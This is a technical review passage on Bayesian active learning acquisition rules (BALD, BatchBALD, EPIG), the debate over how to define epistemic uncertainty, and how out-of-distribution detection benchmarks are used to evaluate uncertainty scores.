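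In active learning, an engineer trains a model on a few labelled examples and uses an "acquisition function" to score a large pool of unlabelled ones. A person labels the highest-scoring examples, and the engineer adds them to the training set, retrains the model and repeats the process. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels than random choice would need, which saves money when the labeller is a medical specialist.

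### The BALD score as a buying rule

Since the BALD score measures how much a label should teach us about the weights, the rule is to buy the label with the highest score. (Whether the score measures reducible uncertainty is disputed.) Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, applied it to image networks using MC dropout. If pass t gives class c the probability p_ct, and p̄_c is the average over T passes, rearranging the earlier decomposition gives

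BALD(x) = −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c + (1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_ct log p_ct

They compared BALD with three other uncertainty rules. Maximum entropy uses the predictive entropy alone. Variation ratios, another measure of total uncertainty, is one minus the highest average class probability. Mean standard deviation measures how much each class's probability varies between passes.

Each run started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and added ten at a time. The table gives the number of images acquired before the test error fell to each level, averaged over three runs.

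| Acquisition rule | 10% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratios | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Maximum entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

BALD reached 5% error with 60% fewer labels than random choice, but variation ratios did slightly better. The experiment therefore supports choosing by uncertainty, but not by epistemic uncertainty in particular. MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, so measures of total and epistemic uncertainty probably rank its images similarly. But choosing by softmax entropy worked badly in Mukhoti and colleagues' pool of mostly ambiguous digits.

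Gal and colleagues also repeated the experiment with dropout turned off after training. Accuracy rose more slowly and levelled off lower. BALD measures disagreement between sampled networks, so with only one network every image scores zero and the drop was inevitable. The drop for the other two rules they tested, maximum entropy and variation ratios, is better evidence that averaging over sampled models helps.

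For a more realistic test, they used 900 photographs of skin lesions, of which 173 were malignant, and a network pretrained on ImageNet. They set aside 200 images for testing, started training on 100 and added 100 per round. BALD reached a higher AUROC in fewer rounds than random choice and found more of the malignant lesions. After four rounds, the network trained on BALD's selections outperformed one trained on all the available images, perhaps because BALD had avoided images with contradictory labels. The variation ratios method failed because it gave every image in the pool the same score. The test sets were small, though, and results varied widely between two random divisions of the data, so the size of BALD's advantage is uncertain.

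### Buying labels in batches

Retraining after every label is slow and keeps the expert waiting, so engineers request labels in batches. The simplest batch is the highest-scoring inputs, but near-identical inputs get near-identical scores. If the dog-breed website's pool contains ten video frames of one puppy whose breed the model is unsure of, all ten may rank at the top, although labelling one would give the model most of the information it could get from all ten.

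Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, scored the batch as a whole, using the mutual information between all its labels together and the weights:

BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_b) = H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σ_i expected entropy of y_i

The first term is the entropy of the joint prediction, which counts shared information only once. The earlier photograph, to which half the sampled models give a 99% chance of dog and half a 99% chance of cat, has a BALD score of 0.637. Adding the scores of two copies gives 1.274, but their joint score is only 0.678. The first label almost settles which half of the models is right, so the second copy adds just 0.041. A different photograph, to which half the models give an 80% chance of dog and half an 80% chance of cat, has a BALD score of only 0.193. If the models' split on this photograph is unrelated to their split on the first, it adds the full 0.193. BatchBALD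 would then choose it over the copy, while BALD would choose the copy.

There are too many possible batches to check them all, so the algorithm builds one step by step, each time adding the input that raises the joint score most. Kirsch and colleagues proved that this achieves at least 63% of the best possible score. The joint entropy takes the most computation, since ten images with ten classes have ten billion possible combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues calculated it exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch and estimated it by sampling after that. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023) proposed an approximation that needs less computation for large batches in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*.

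To test the effect of duplicates, Kirsch and colleagues built Repeated MNIST, which contains three copies of every training digit with a little noise added. With labels acquired ten at a time, plain BALD did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD still performed well. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD typically needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. Duplication is a practical problem even in a standard dataset. On EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits and no deliberate copies, BALD also failed to beat random choice, but BatchBALD did.

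### Information about the predictions that matter

BALD and BatchBALD both value information about the weights for its own sake. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, pointed out that users mostly care about predictions, and that a label can tell us a lot about the weights without improving any prediction of interest. Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). The user specifies a distribution of target inputs x*, and the score is the average reduction in uncertainty about their labels y*:

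EPIG(x) = average over x* and y of [ H(y* | x*) − H(y* | x*, x, y) ]

A small version of their example shows how the two rules can conflict. Suppose we want to predict a label at the input 0.5 using a Gaussian process. The function has a prior variance of 1 everywhere, its values at distant inputs are practically independent, and the label noise has a variance of 1. We already have one label at 0.5, which halves the function's variance there.

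| Next label to buy | BALD score | EPIG for predictions at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At 0.5 again | ½ log 1.5 = 0.20 | 0.06 |
| At 10 | ½ log 2 = 0.35 | practically 0 |

BALD selects the input at 10, where the model's epistemic uncertainty is highest, even though the label would be useless for the task; EPIG does not. In the full example, the user acquires more and more labels at inputs further and further away. The BALD score of the whole set grows without limit, while the information the labels provide about the predictions of interest shrinks to zero.

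For a classifier, EPIG can use the same sampled models as BALD, without retraining for each candidate. A candidate's EPIG is high when learning which models are right about it would also help us decide which ones to trust about the targets. EPIG takes more computation than BALD because it also compares candidates with target inputs.

BALD does worst on large, messy pools because they contain more obscure inputs for it to choose. On a two-dimensional problem with a pool of 100,000 points, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did far worse than random choice while EPIG did well. On three variants of MNIST, EPIG beat both BALD and random choice, and its lead over BALD was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG kept its advantage even when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool, without any knowledge of the real task.

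The idea predates its name, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to a 1992 proposal by David MacKay. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts it to pretrained models for tabular data, which take labelled examples as part of their input and keep their weights fixed. A candidate's score is zero exactly when none of its possible labels would change the target prediction, which is the test of epistemic uncertainty that active learning started from.

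EPIG fits the original safety argument less well. If the target distribution for the dog-breed website contains only dogs, EPIG is unlikely to select a cat for labelling, and the network may learn little about cats. This is efficient if cats never appear. BALD tends to select unusual inputs, which wastes labels on most tasks but could help with the rare input that nobody thought to include among the targets.

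### The bias that selection introduces

Choosing informative examples to label makes the training set unrepresentative of the population. Suppose a pool has 900 easy images, each with a loss of 0.1, and 100 hard ones, each with a loss of 1. The average loss over the pool is 0.19. If half of the labelled images are hard, the average loss over the labelled set is 0.55, and both training and evaluation use that figure instead of 0.19.

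Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, corrected this by weighting each label according to its chance of selection. With N images in the pool and M labels in total, the loss on the m-th image gets the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1 ]

where q_m is the probability with which the rule picked that image at that step. Under random choice every weight is 1. In the example, each hard image has five times the chance of selection that it would have under random choice. As long as the labelled images are a small share of the pool, the weights are therefore about 0.2 for hard images and 1.8 for easy ones. The weighted average comes back to 0.19.

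The correction works fully only if every image has some chance of being selected. BALD always picks the highest-scoring images, so engineers must add randomness, for instance by making high-scoring images likelier, but not certain, to be picked. A hospital that gets a radiologist's opinion only on the most doubtful tenth of its scans cannot use the correction to estimate its overall error rate, because the other scans had no chance of being selected.

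Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights removed the bias as intended and improved linear regression, but slightly harmed Bayesian neural networks. They attributed this to flexible networks fitting their training examples too well, which makes the training loss too low, while active selection makes it too high. These errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the model worse. They recommended using the weights to evaluate finished models, since evaluation involves no fitting.

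### Galaxy Zoo

Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify photographs of galaxies online, was an early large-scale use of these methods. Around 2019, collecting 40 volunteer classifications for each of the 350,000 suitable galaxies in one survey would have taken about five years. In *Galaxy Zoo*, Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019) trained dropout networks to predict how volunteers would vote and used BALD to choose which galaxies to show them.

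They simulated the process with votes that volunteers had already cast. BALD needed 60% fewer new galaxies than random choice (256 instead of 640) to reach the same error in predicting whether people would call a galaxy smooth. It needed just over a third fewer (1,280 instead of 2,048) for predicting whether they would see a central bar. These are the largest gains on the curves, and the advantage disappeared by about 3,000 galaxies for the first question and 6,000 for the second. Part of the gain probably came from a more balanced training set, because most galaxies in the catalogue are smooth and BALD picked more of the others.

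The project introduced active learning on the live site in June 2019. In each cycle, it uploaded the 1,000 most informative galaxies from a random set of 32,768 (*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, 2021). Galaxies selected this way received 40 classifications, and the others received at least five. For the next campaign, described in *Galaxy Zoo DESI* (2023), the project went back to choosing galaxies at random.

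A more recent version, in *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), on the Cosmic Dawn survey, saves labour mostly by having the model deal quickly with smooth galaxies and leaving those likely to have features to the volunteers. Early testing suggested that this would finish about 77% of galaxies early and speed up classification about fivefold. This is closer to selective prediction than to BALD, because much of the saving comes from galaxies that people no longer need to examine closely.

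### Which human preferences to collect

Developers of language models pay people to say which of two answers is better, then train a "preference model" to predict those choices. An earlier attempt to pick the pairs with BALD did no better than picking them at random. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, a paper from OATML and another Oxford group, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) blamed this partly on duplicate prompts. In their own experiment, only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct.

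Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety to the BALD score:

score = BALD score of the pair + β × entropy of the chosen prompts

The BALD score comes from an ensemble of small networks that share one frozen language model, which avoids training several large models. The second term uses the language model's features and is higher for prompts far from those already chosen. The constant β balances the two terms.

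On preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice, and BALD again showed no benefit. On news summaries, which differed from the training data, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer. The reduction on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% when Melo and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. They measured how well the preference model predicted human choices on held-out examples but did not use it to train a language model, so the results do not establish that a chatbot trained with fewer labels would be equally good.

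### When random choice is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did measure the trained language model. The experiments used online direct preference optimisation, in which a model writes several answers, a judge picks the better of two, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. The active rule selected the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers that the model separated most strongly. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per training cycle.

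Active selection did help in one case, when Oh and colleagues trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Random choice sometimes led to a collapse in general ability, with an average loss of about 10 percentage points on standard benchmarks under one judge, and active selection avoided this. They tested only one active rule, which was not BALD, on models of up to 7 billion parameters with AI judges. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the saving from BAL-PM, but it casts doubt on how much of such a saving carries over to the final model. However, *ActiveDPO* (2025) and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) both report gains from new selection rules on real preference data.

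Studies in the wider field disagree in similar ways. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, cite a comparison in which random choice beat most active rules in 89% of experiments, and another in which more than half the rules had no significant advantage over it. They attribute the contradictions to differences in experimental settings, such as the datasets, the batch size and even the code for each rule. On MNIST, for example, BALD needed 335 labels to reach 5% error in 2017 but only 250 when Kirsch and colleagues ran it with a different network and training procedure. That reduction of 85 labels is larger than the further 50 that BatchBALD saved.

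Pretraining is another reason to expect smaller gains, since a network that already has good features needs fewer labels of any kind. The evidence is mixed. *Pretrained Model Representations as Acquisition Signals for Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026) tested models that predict the forces between atoms. When the training data were chosen at random, pretraining lowered the final error from 143 to 112 (in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström). Combining pretraining with one of the better selection rules lowered it to about 46. Those rules used the network's internal features or gradients rather than the BALD score.

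For image classification, a pretrained model may be more useful as a source of labels. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) combined human labels with guesses from a large pretrained model, on a version of CIFAR-10 with some rare classes and some wrong labels. The combination beat ordinary active learning by a wide margin, though the benefit shrank when a weaker model supplied the guesses. Gal and colleagues' earlier MNIST experiments had a similar result. With 1,000 labels, their best active rule reached 1.64% error, while a method that also learned from 59,000 unlabelled digits reached 0.84%, though it used a larger network.

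An uncertainty estimate can be accurate and still fail to beat random choice. If almost any label would improve the model equally, even a perfect ranking doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Success is also ambiguous, because a selection rule may beat random choice by finding rare classes, as BALD did with malignant lesions, or varied prompts, as BAL-PM did by design. The clearest evidence that the estimates track what the model doesn't know comes from small training sets and pools with many ambiguous or irrelevant inputs, where a poor rule does worse than random choice.

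## The dispute over what epistemic uncertainty means

Researchers in active learning treat the BALD score as a measure of how much a model still has to learn. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argued that it can be a poor measure of this, and that researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for several quantities that can differ. The criticism comes partly from within OATML, whose *Group Members* page lists the paper's first and last authors, Freddie Bickford Smith and Tom Rainforth, as associate members.

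### Three quantities with one name

Much of the confusion, on this account, goes back to Gal's own early papers, which attached the term to three things:

- the entropy of the weights, or how spread out the posterior is
- the BALD score, or how much information about the weights the model expects from the next label
- the long-run drop, or how far predictive entropy would fall if the model trained on unlimited further data

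A coin with an unknown bias shows how much these can differ. Suppose the coin is in fact fair and the model's only "weight" is the chance of heads. The model starts out treating every value of that weight as equally plausible, and the first flip lands heads. It now predicts heads with probability 2/3, so its predictive entropy is 0.637 nats.

| Quantity after one flip | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the belief about the weight | −0.193 |
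| BALD score of the next flip | 0.137 |
| Long-run drop in predictive entropy | −0.057 |

The first value is negative because the entropy of a continuous quantity can fall below zero, which makes it an odd measure of ignorance. Entropy has a further problem in neural networks, because many settings of the weights produce identical predictions. Reordering ten hidden units, along with their connections, gives 3.6 million weight settings that all compute the same function. No amount of data can distinguish these settings, so they can add 15 nats to the entropy of the weights without making any prediction more uncertain. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses this leftover uncertainty in networks with more weights than they need.

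Another reason the BALD score differs from the long-run drop is that it averages over possible futures, weighted by the model's probabilities. After one head, the model still gives a lot of weight to heavily biased coins, and further flips of such a coin would make its predictions much more certain. But the coin is fair, so predictive entropy will rise from 0.637 to 0.693, and the score gets both the sign and the size of the change wrong.

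Bickford Smith and colleagues found that "aleatoric uncertainty" is also used for four different quantities: the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the expected entropy of the sampled models, and the entropy that would remain with unlimited data.

### Starting from a decision

Their replacement, which draws on decision theory from the 1960s and 1990s, begins with what the user has to decide and what mistakes cost. Let z be the unknown outcome, a an action, and loss(a, z) the cost of taking that action when the outcome is z. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, judged by the model's own beliefs:

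uncertainty = min over a of E[ loss(a, z) ]

Two familiar measures follow directly. If the action is a single guess and the loss is squared error, then

E[(a − z)²] = Var(z) + (a − mean of z)²

The best guess is the mean, which removes the second term and leaves the variance.

If the action is a whole probability distribution and the loss is −log a(z), the expected loss under a belief p is

E[−log a(z)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ a)

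The divergence is zero only when a equals p, so the best action is to report one's actual belief, and the remaining expected loss is the entropy. Variance and entropy therefore come from different choices of loss function, not from rival theories of uncertainty.

Other losses can reverse the order in which entropy ranks cases. Suppose that missing a cancer carries a loss of 100 and an unnecessary referral a loss of 1, and that uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action. For a patient with a 50% chance of cancer, the best action is to refer, so the uncertainty is 0.5. For a patient with a 1% chance, the expected loss is 0.99 for referral and 1 for doing nothing, so the uncertainty is 0.99. Entropy is higher for the first patient.

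The reducible part is the amount by which this uncertainty should fall after m more observations:

expected reduction = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after m observations

Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the rule for collecting data. The definition doesn't require a distribution over weights, so it also covers single networks. With unlimited data, it rigorously separates reducible from irreducible uncertainty. Since real data is limited, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend focusing more on the reduction a realistic budget would achieve than on that split. Estimating even this reduction usually requires the model to simulate data it has not seen, so if the model's beliefs are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

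Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, tested loss-based measures with separate aleatoric and epistemic parts. In selective prediction, the best measure used the same loss as the task. The older BALD score was best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In active learning, the best was an epistemic measure based on zero-one loss, which is 1 when the top class is wrong and 0 otherwise. That measure is zero whenever all the sampled models favour the same class, however much their confidence varies. The results support choosing a measure to suit the task, and still using BALD for some tasks.

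### Why a poor estimate can choose good data

The BALD score may estimate long-run learning badly, but Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that it succeeds in active learning because it is better at estimating how much the next label will reveal about the weights.

After the first head, the next flip of the fair coin will provide an average of 0.085 nats of information about the bias. The BALD score of 0.137 is too high by about 0.05 as an estimate of this figure, but is off by 0.19 as an estimate of the long-run drop. The paper's experiments, on a fair coin and on draws from a bell curve, showed the same pattern, and both errors shrank as the number of observations rose to 1,000. An engineer who buys labels one or ten at a time needs only the short-run figure, and only to rank the candidates.

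In the active-learning problems they examined, predictive entropy usually estimated the long-run drop in uncertainty better than BALD did, yet BALD chose more useful data. This counts against the idea that BALD succeeds by measuring long-run reducible uncertainty. They do not claim that the short-run explanation holds everywhere.

### Ignorance or conflict

In an earlier objection, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argued in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the BALD score measures conflict between hypotheses and not ignorance. They proposed properties that any measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, including that it should be greatest when the model knows nothing. For two classes, they represented this state by treating every probability of the positive class as equally plausible. The BALD score is then only 28% of the total uncertainty, and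 the other 72% counts as aleatoric. The score reaches 100% of the total when the model has ruled out everything except "certainly positive" and "certainly negative", even though such a model knows more than one that has ruled out nothing.

They also questioned whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. A model with no data should have maximum total and epistemic uncertainty. If both use the same scale, nothing is left for aleatoric uncertainty, even when the labels are noisy.

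The experiments used ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation. In three of four cases, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew, even though more training data should not lower the noise in the labels. Reducing images to about 3 × 3 pixels made accuracy collapse, but measured epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed very low.

The decision-theoretic view weakens the first objection. In both of the states that Wimmer and colleagues compare, the best forecast is 50/50 and the expected log loss is the same, but a label is more useful in one than in the other. If the model has narrowed the probability to either 0 or 1, one label shows which is right, whereas if every probability is still possible, one label shows little. The score therefore ranks the two states correctly for someone buying labels, but incorrectly for someone who wants to know how much the model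 has ruled out.

*JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, replies on practical grounds that networks tend to be near-certain far from their training data. An ensemble split between two certain predictions therefore usually means that the input is very unfamiliar, not that any possibility has been ruled out. The paper recommends treating both states as very high epistemic uncertainty without worrying about which is higher.

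### More data or different data

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (June 2026) proves that this definition and the BALD measure cannot both be right.

The proof uses two regions. All the training data come from region A, where labels are fair coin flips. In region B the labels are either all heads or all tails, and nothing in region A indicates which. An ideal Bayesian model has 0.693 nats of uncertainty about a label in region B, and the BALD measure classes all of it as epistemic. A million more examples from region A would not reduce it, so by the definition it is not epistemic, even though a single label from region B would remove it.

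The paper therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only different data would remove. The uncertainty about the cat on the dog-breed website is mostly of the third kind. The website's owner cannot tell from a single epistemic score whether to collect more photographs of dogs or to start photographing other animals.

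One can object that "reducible" only meant reducible in principle, by some data or other. The paper replies that anyone who says this concedes the main point, because reducibility then depends on which data one can collect. Bickford Smith and colleagues had already included that dependence in their definition through the rule for collecting data. The paper adds that engineers rely on the stricter meaning whenever they validate a method by showing that its uncertainty falls as the dataset grows.

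Having no data from region B is an extreme case, but having very little is barely better. If one training example in 10,000 came from region B, a sample of 1,000 examples would probably contain none.

### The split as a working guide

Engineers had a more relaxed view of the distinction long before deep learning. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural safety, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) called an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. On this view, the labels apply within a particular model and reflect what the modeller plans to work on. They also warn that if several components depend on the same unknown quantity, their failures are not independent, and an engineer who treats that unknown as separate random noise in each component will miss that dependence.

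*JUCAL* defends the split in similar terms. It argues that more observations reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more useful measurements of each case reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In tests on six text-classification problems, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell as the training sets grew on all six with one version of the method and on five with another.

More examples should leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged, but the estimates rose on some datasets, fell on others, and rose on average. *JUCAL* attributes this to imprecise estimates of the noise when training data are scarce. It also says that the estimates are noisy and that its experiments are too limited to settle the matter.

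The guide also depends on what counts as a row. If each hospital patient is one observation, measuring a patient more often adds columns and reduces aleatoric uncertainty. If each measurement is an observation, the extra measurements add rows and reduce epistemic uncertainty.

The usual estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty hardly separate the two. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* cites Mucsányi and colleagues, who found rank correlations of between 0.8 and 0.999 between the two estimates from the standard decomposition in all twelve methods they tested. At that level, the two scores would mostly pick out the same inputs. The post supports keeping both words as rough labels, provided that authors say exactly what they mean each time.

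### A model's beliefs and the world

These measures are all calculated from the model's own beliefs, and for safety that shared limit matters more than the choice between them. If the beliefs are false, the best action under them can be terrible even when the model assigns it a low expected loss.

Squared error makes the gap explicit. If a model's best guess meets real outcomes, then

average squared error = (model's mean − true mean)² + variance of the outcomes

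This formula does not include the model's own variance. Suppose a car's perception system puts an obstacle at 14 metres with a variance of 1, while the true distances in such scenes average 10 metres, also with a variance of 1. The system's uncertainty is 1, but its average squared error is 17.

A model's uncertainty can also be high where its error is low. In one illustration, Bickford Smith and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to two points on an S-shaped curve. Midway between the points, its variance is about 0.97, but its average squared error is only 0.01 because its prediction happens to be right. They concluded that uncertainty alone does not reliably indicate whether to trust a model, and that developers need to test it against outcomes from outside the model.

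Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, trained networks on a curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with few examples. They repeated the training with 20 datasets and ten random starts to measure how much the predictions varied. The variation shrank as the datasets grew, even where the predictions remained far from the true curve. The networks were consistently wrong in the same way, and such a model's estimate of the noise in the data can include its own error. *JUCAL* replies that a flexible enough network can represent any such curve, but Jiménez and colleagues point out that some bias is unavoidable with finite data.

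Calibration tests compare a model's forecasts with real outcomes, but they can miss a faulty epistemic score. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows this with a noisier version of the two-region problem, in which the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats. As eight small networks trained, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because each learned the same 50/50 forecast, which is perfectly calibrated. A system that uses disagreement between the networks to decide which cases to refer to a person would not refer this one, though a system that uses total uncertainty still would.

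## Out-of-distribution detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty

Researchers cannot directly measure a network's true epistemic uncertainty about an image, so they evaluate epistemic scores indirectly. They most often check whether a score is higher on out-of-distribution (OOD) images than on images like the training data. Much of the evidence for deep ensembles, DUQ and DDU comes from this test.

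### The test and the inference

An experimenter trains a network on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, then computes its uncertainty on held-out images from that dataset and on images from another, such as SVHN's house numbers. The reported result is the AUROC for separating the two sets of images by uncertainty. The OOD images need no labels, so almost any second collection of images will work.

Researchers treat a high AUROC in OOD detection as evidence that the score represents epistemic uncertainty well. *Probly*, the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, describes OOD detection as the usual proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) calls strong performance "an indication of a good epistemic uncertainty representation". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025)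 more cautiously presents the link between OOD inputs and high epistemic uncertainty as a common assumption.

For the inference to work, the model's epistemic uncertainty must be higher on the OOD images than on the familiar ones. That is plausible for house numbers but less so for a slightly blurred photograph of a dog, which a good breed classifier may still label correctly. Epistemic uncertainty must also be low on the familiar images, but any large dataset contains rare breeds and odd poses with few training examples. Finally, the inference requires a high AUROC to be hard to get in any other way, which is not the case. If every OOD photograph were darker than every familiar one, ranking the images by darkness would give an AUROC of 1 without using the model.

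### What an ideal detector would measure

Statistical theory gives the best possible score for this test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about choosing between two hypotheses, no score has a higher AUROC than the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_OOD(x) / p_familiar(x)

which compares how densely the two datasets cover the neighbourhood of x. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that this ratio does not involve the labels or the prediction task. Suppose two classifiers train on the same dog photographs, one to name the breed and the other to name the colour of the collar. They are ignorant about different things, yet their ideal OOD detector is identical. The ratio also stays the same however much the model has learned, whereas epistemic uncertainty should fall.

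Because the likelihood ratio depends on the OOD dataset as well as the familiar one, no single score can be best for every kind of OOD data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives an example in which the familiar data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow a much narrower one with the same mean. If the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all the OOD points lie close to zero, where familiar data are densest. A detector that flags points where familiar data are rare then has an AUROC of 0.06, far worse than guessing. A detector that uses the likelihood ratio flags points near zero and has an AUROC of 0.94.

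Something similar happens with real images. Zhang and Wischik cite an experiment in which a density model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. They distinguish finding outliers, which are unusual points under the training distribution, from detecting points from a different distribution.

A model can represent its training data worse and still detect OOD data better, so a higher AUROC need not mean a better model of the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the familiar data have mean 0, the OOD data have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the familiar density exactly gets an AUROC of 0.86 by flagging low-density points. A model that wrongly centres the density far to the left assigns lower density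 to larger numbers, and gets 0.92.

### Four kinds of OOD data

In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022), Farquhar and Gal of OATML criticised a standard definition that counts data as out-of-distribution (OOD) whenever their distribution differs from that of the training data. This definition is too broad. If 10% of the training photographs show poodles but 12% of tomorrow's uploads do, those uploads count as OOD, even though no single photograph is unfamiliar.

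Farquhar and Gal separated four meaningful kinds of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Judging roughly by the names, blurred copies of training images would come from a transformed distribution, and scans from a second hospital would come from a related one. For the dog-breed website, the complement would be everything that is not a dog. Artificially constructed images would be synthetic.

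A dog-breed website should still name the breed of a blurred dog, if it can, but it should warn the user when the photo shows a cat. A high AUROC on one kind of data is weak evidence of how well a method will do on another. Farquhar and Gal worried that researchers would believe they had made general progress when their results held only in limited cases, and proposed a template for stating which shifts a paper covers.

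DDU matched an ensemble at detecting new kinds of object when trained on CIFAR-10, but came last at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues. The corruption was strong enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy by 27%, but the test measured sensitivity to image damage rather than to new classes.

### Harder test images

In 2023, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues objected in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the standard pairs of datasets were arbitrary and had become too easy. A Vision Transformer already scored above 0.995 at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, which left almost no room to show that a newer method was better. Jishnu Mukhoti was also first author of the DDU paper, but Gal was not an author of this one, which came from Oxford and Meta.

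They classified OOD images by appearance and by meaning. "Shifted" images look different from the training images but show the same classes, as a sketch of a dog would. "Near OOD" images look similar but show something else, and "far OOD" images differ in both respects. To produce near OOD images, they trained an image generator to minimise

usual generator loss + λ₁ × (visual difference) − λ₂ × (BALD score)

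so that the images would resemble the training set while an ensemble of classifiers disagreed about them. The ensemble had between three and six networks, depending on the dataset. They then discarded images whose BALD scores fell outside a chosen range, which for CIFAR-10 was 0.2 to 0.6. Images below the range were too likely to belong to a training class, and images above it were too unlike the training data.

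Deep ensembles and Vision Transformers, two of the best detectors on the standard benchmarks, did consistently worse on these images. But the models that did best on these images also tended to do best on the standard benchmarks, so the ranking did not change greatly.

The design cannot show that the BALD score measures ignorance, because the score itself determines which images count as unfamiliar. If all the networks confidently gave a generated image the same wrong label, its BALD score would be close to zero and the filter would remove it. Such errors are the most dangerous kind for a system that relies on disagreement between networks to trigger warnings.

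### Telling classes apart and recognising the unfamiliar

Li and colleagues, at New York University and Capital One, went further and argued that no change to the score or dataset would fix the approach. The criticism came from within Bayesian deep learning, since co-author Andrew Gordon Wilson had also worked on the large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study of network posteriors.

They mainly argue that a classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so features that separate cars from trucks may not separate trucks from dogs. The classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels to assign, but a detector has to identify inputs from outside the training distribution.

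To demonstrate this, they trained a residual network on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified about 95% of test images correctly. They used photographs of dogs as the OOD data and scored them by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class, allowing for how the features normally vary. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. In a similar experiment, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

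These are small classifiers, and the dog experiment does not show whether DDU's spectral normalisation would have kept dogs and cats apart. Li and colleagues therefore examined networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and OOD images together with the correct answers, information that no real detector has. The oracle still could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes. Even with the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect. They called this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear oracle might do better.

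More of the error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished the OOD data, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the method worse at detecting textures and photographs of wildlife. An engineer who does not know what the OOD inputs will look like cannot know which directions to keep. This also follows from the likelihood ratio, which requires the density of the OOD data.

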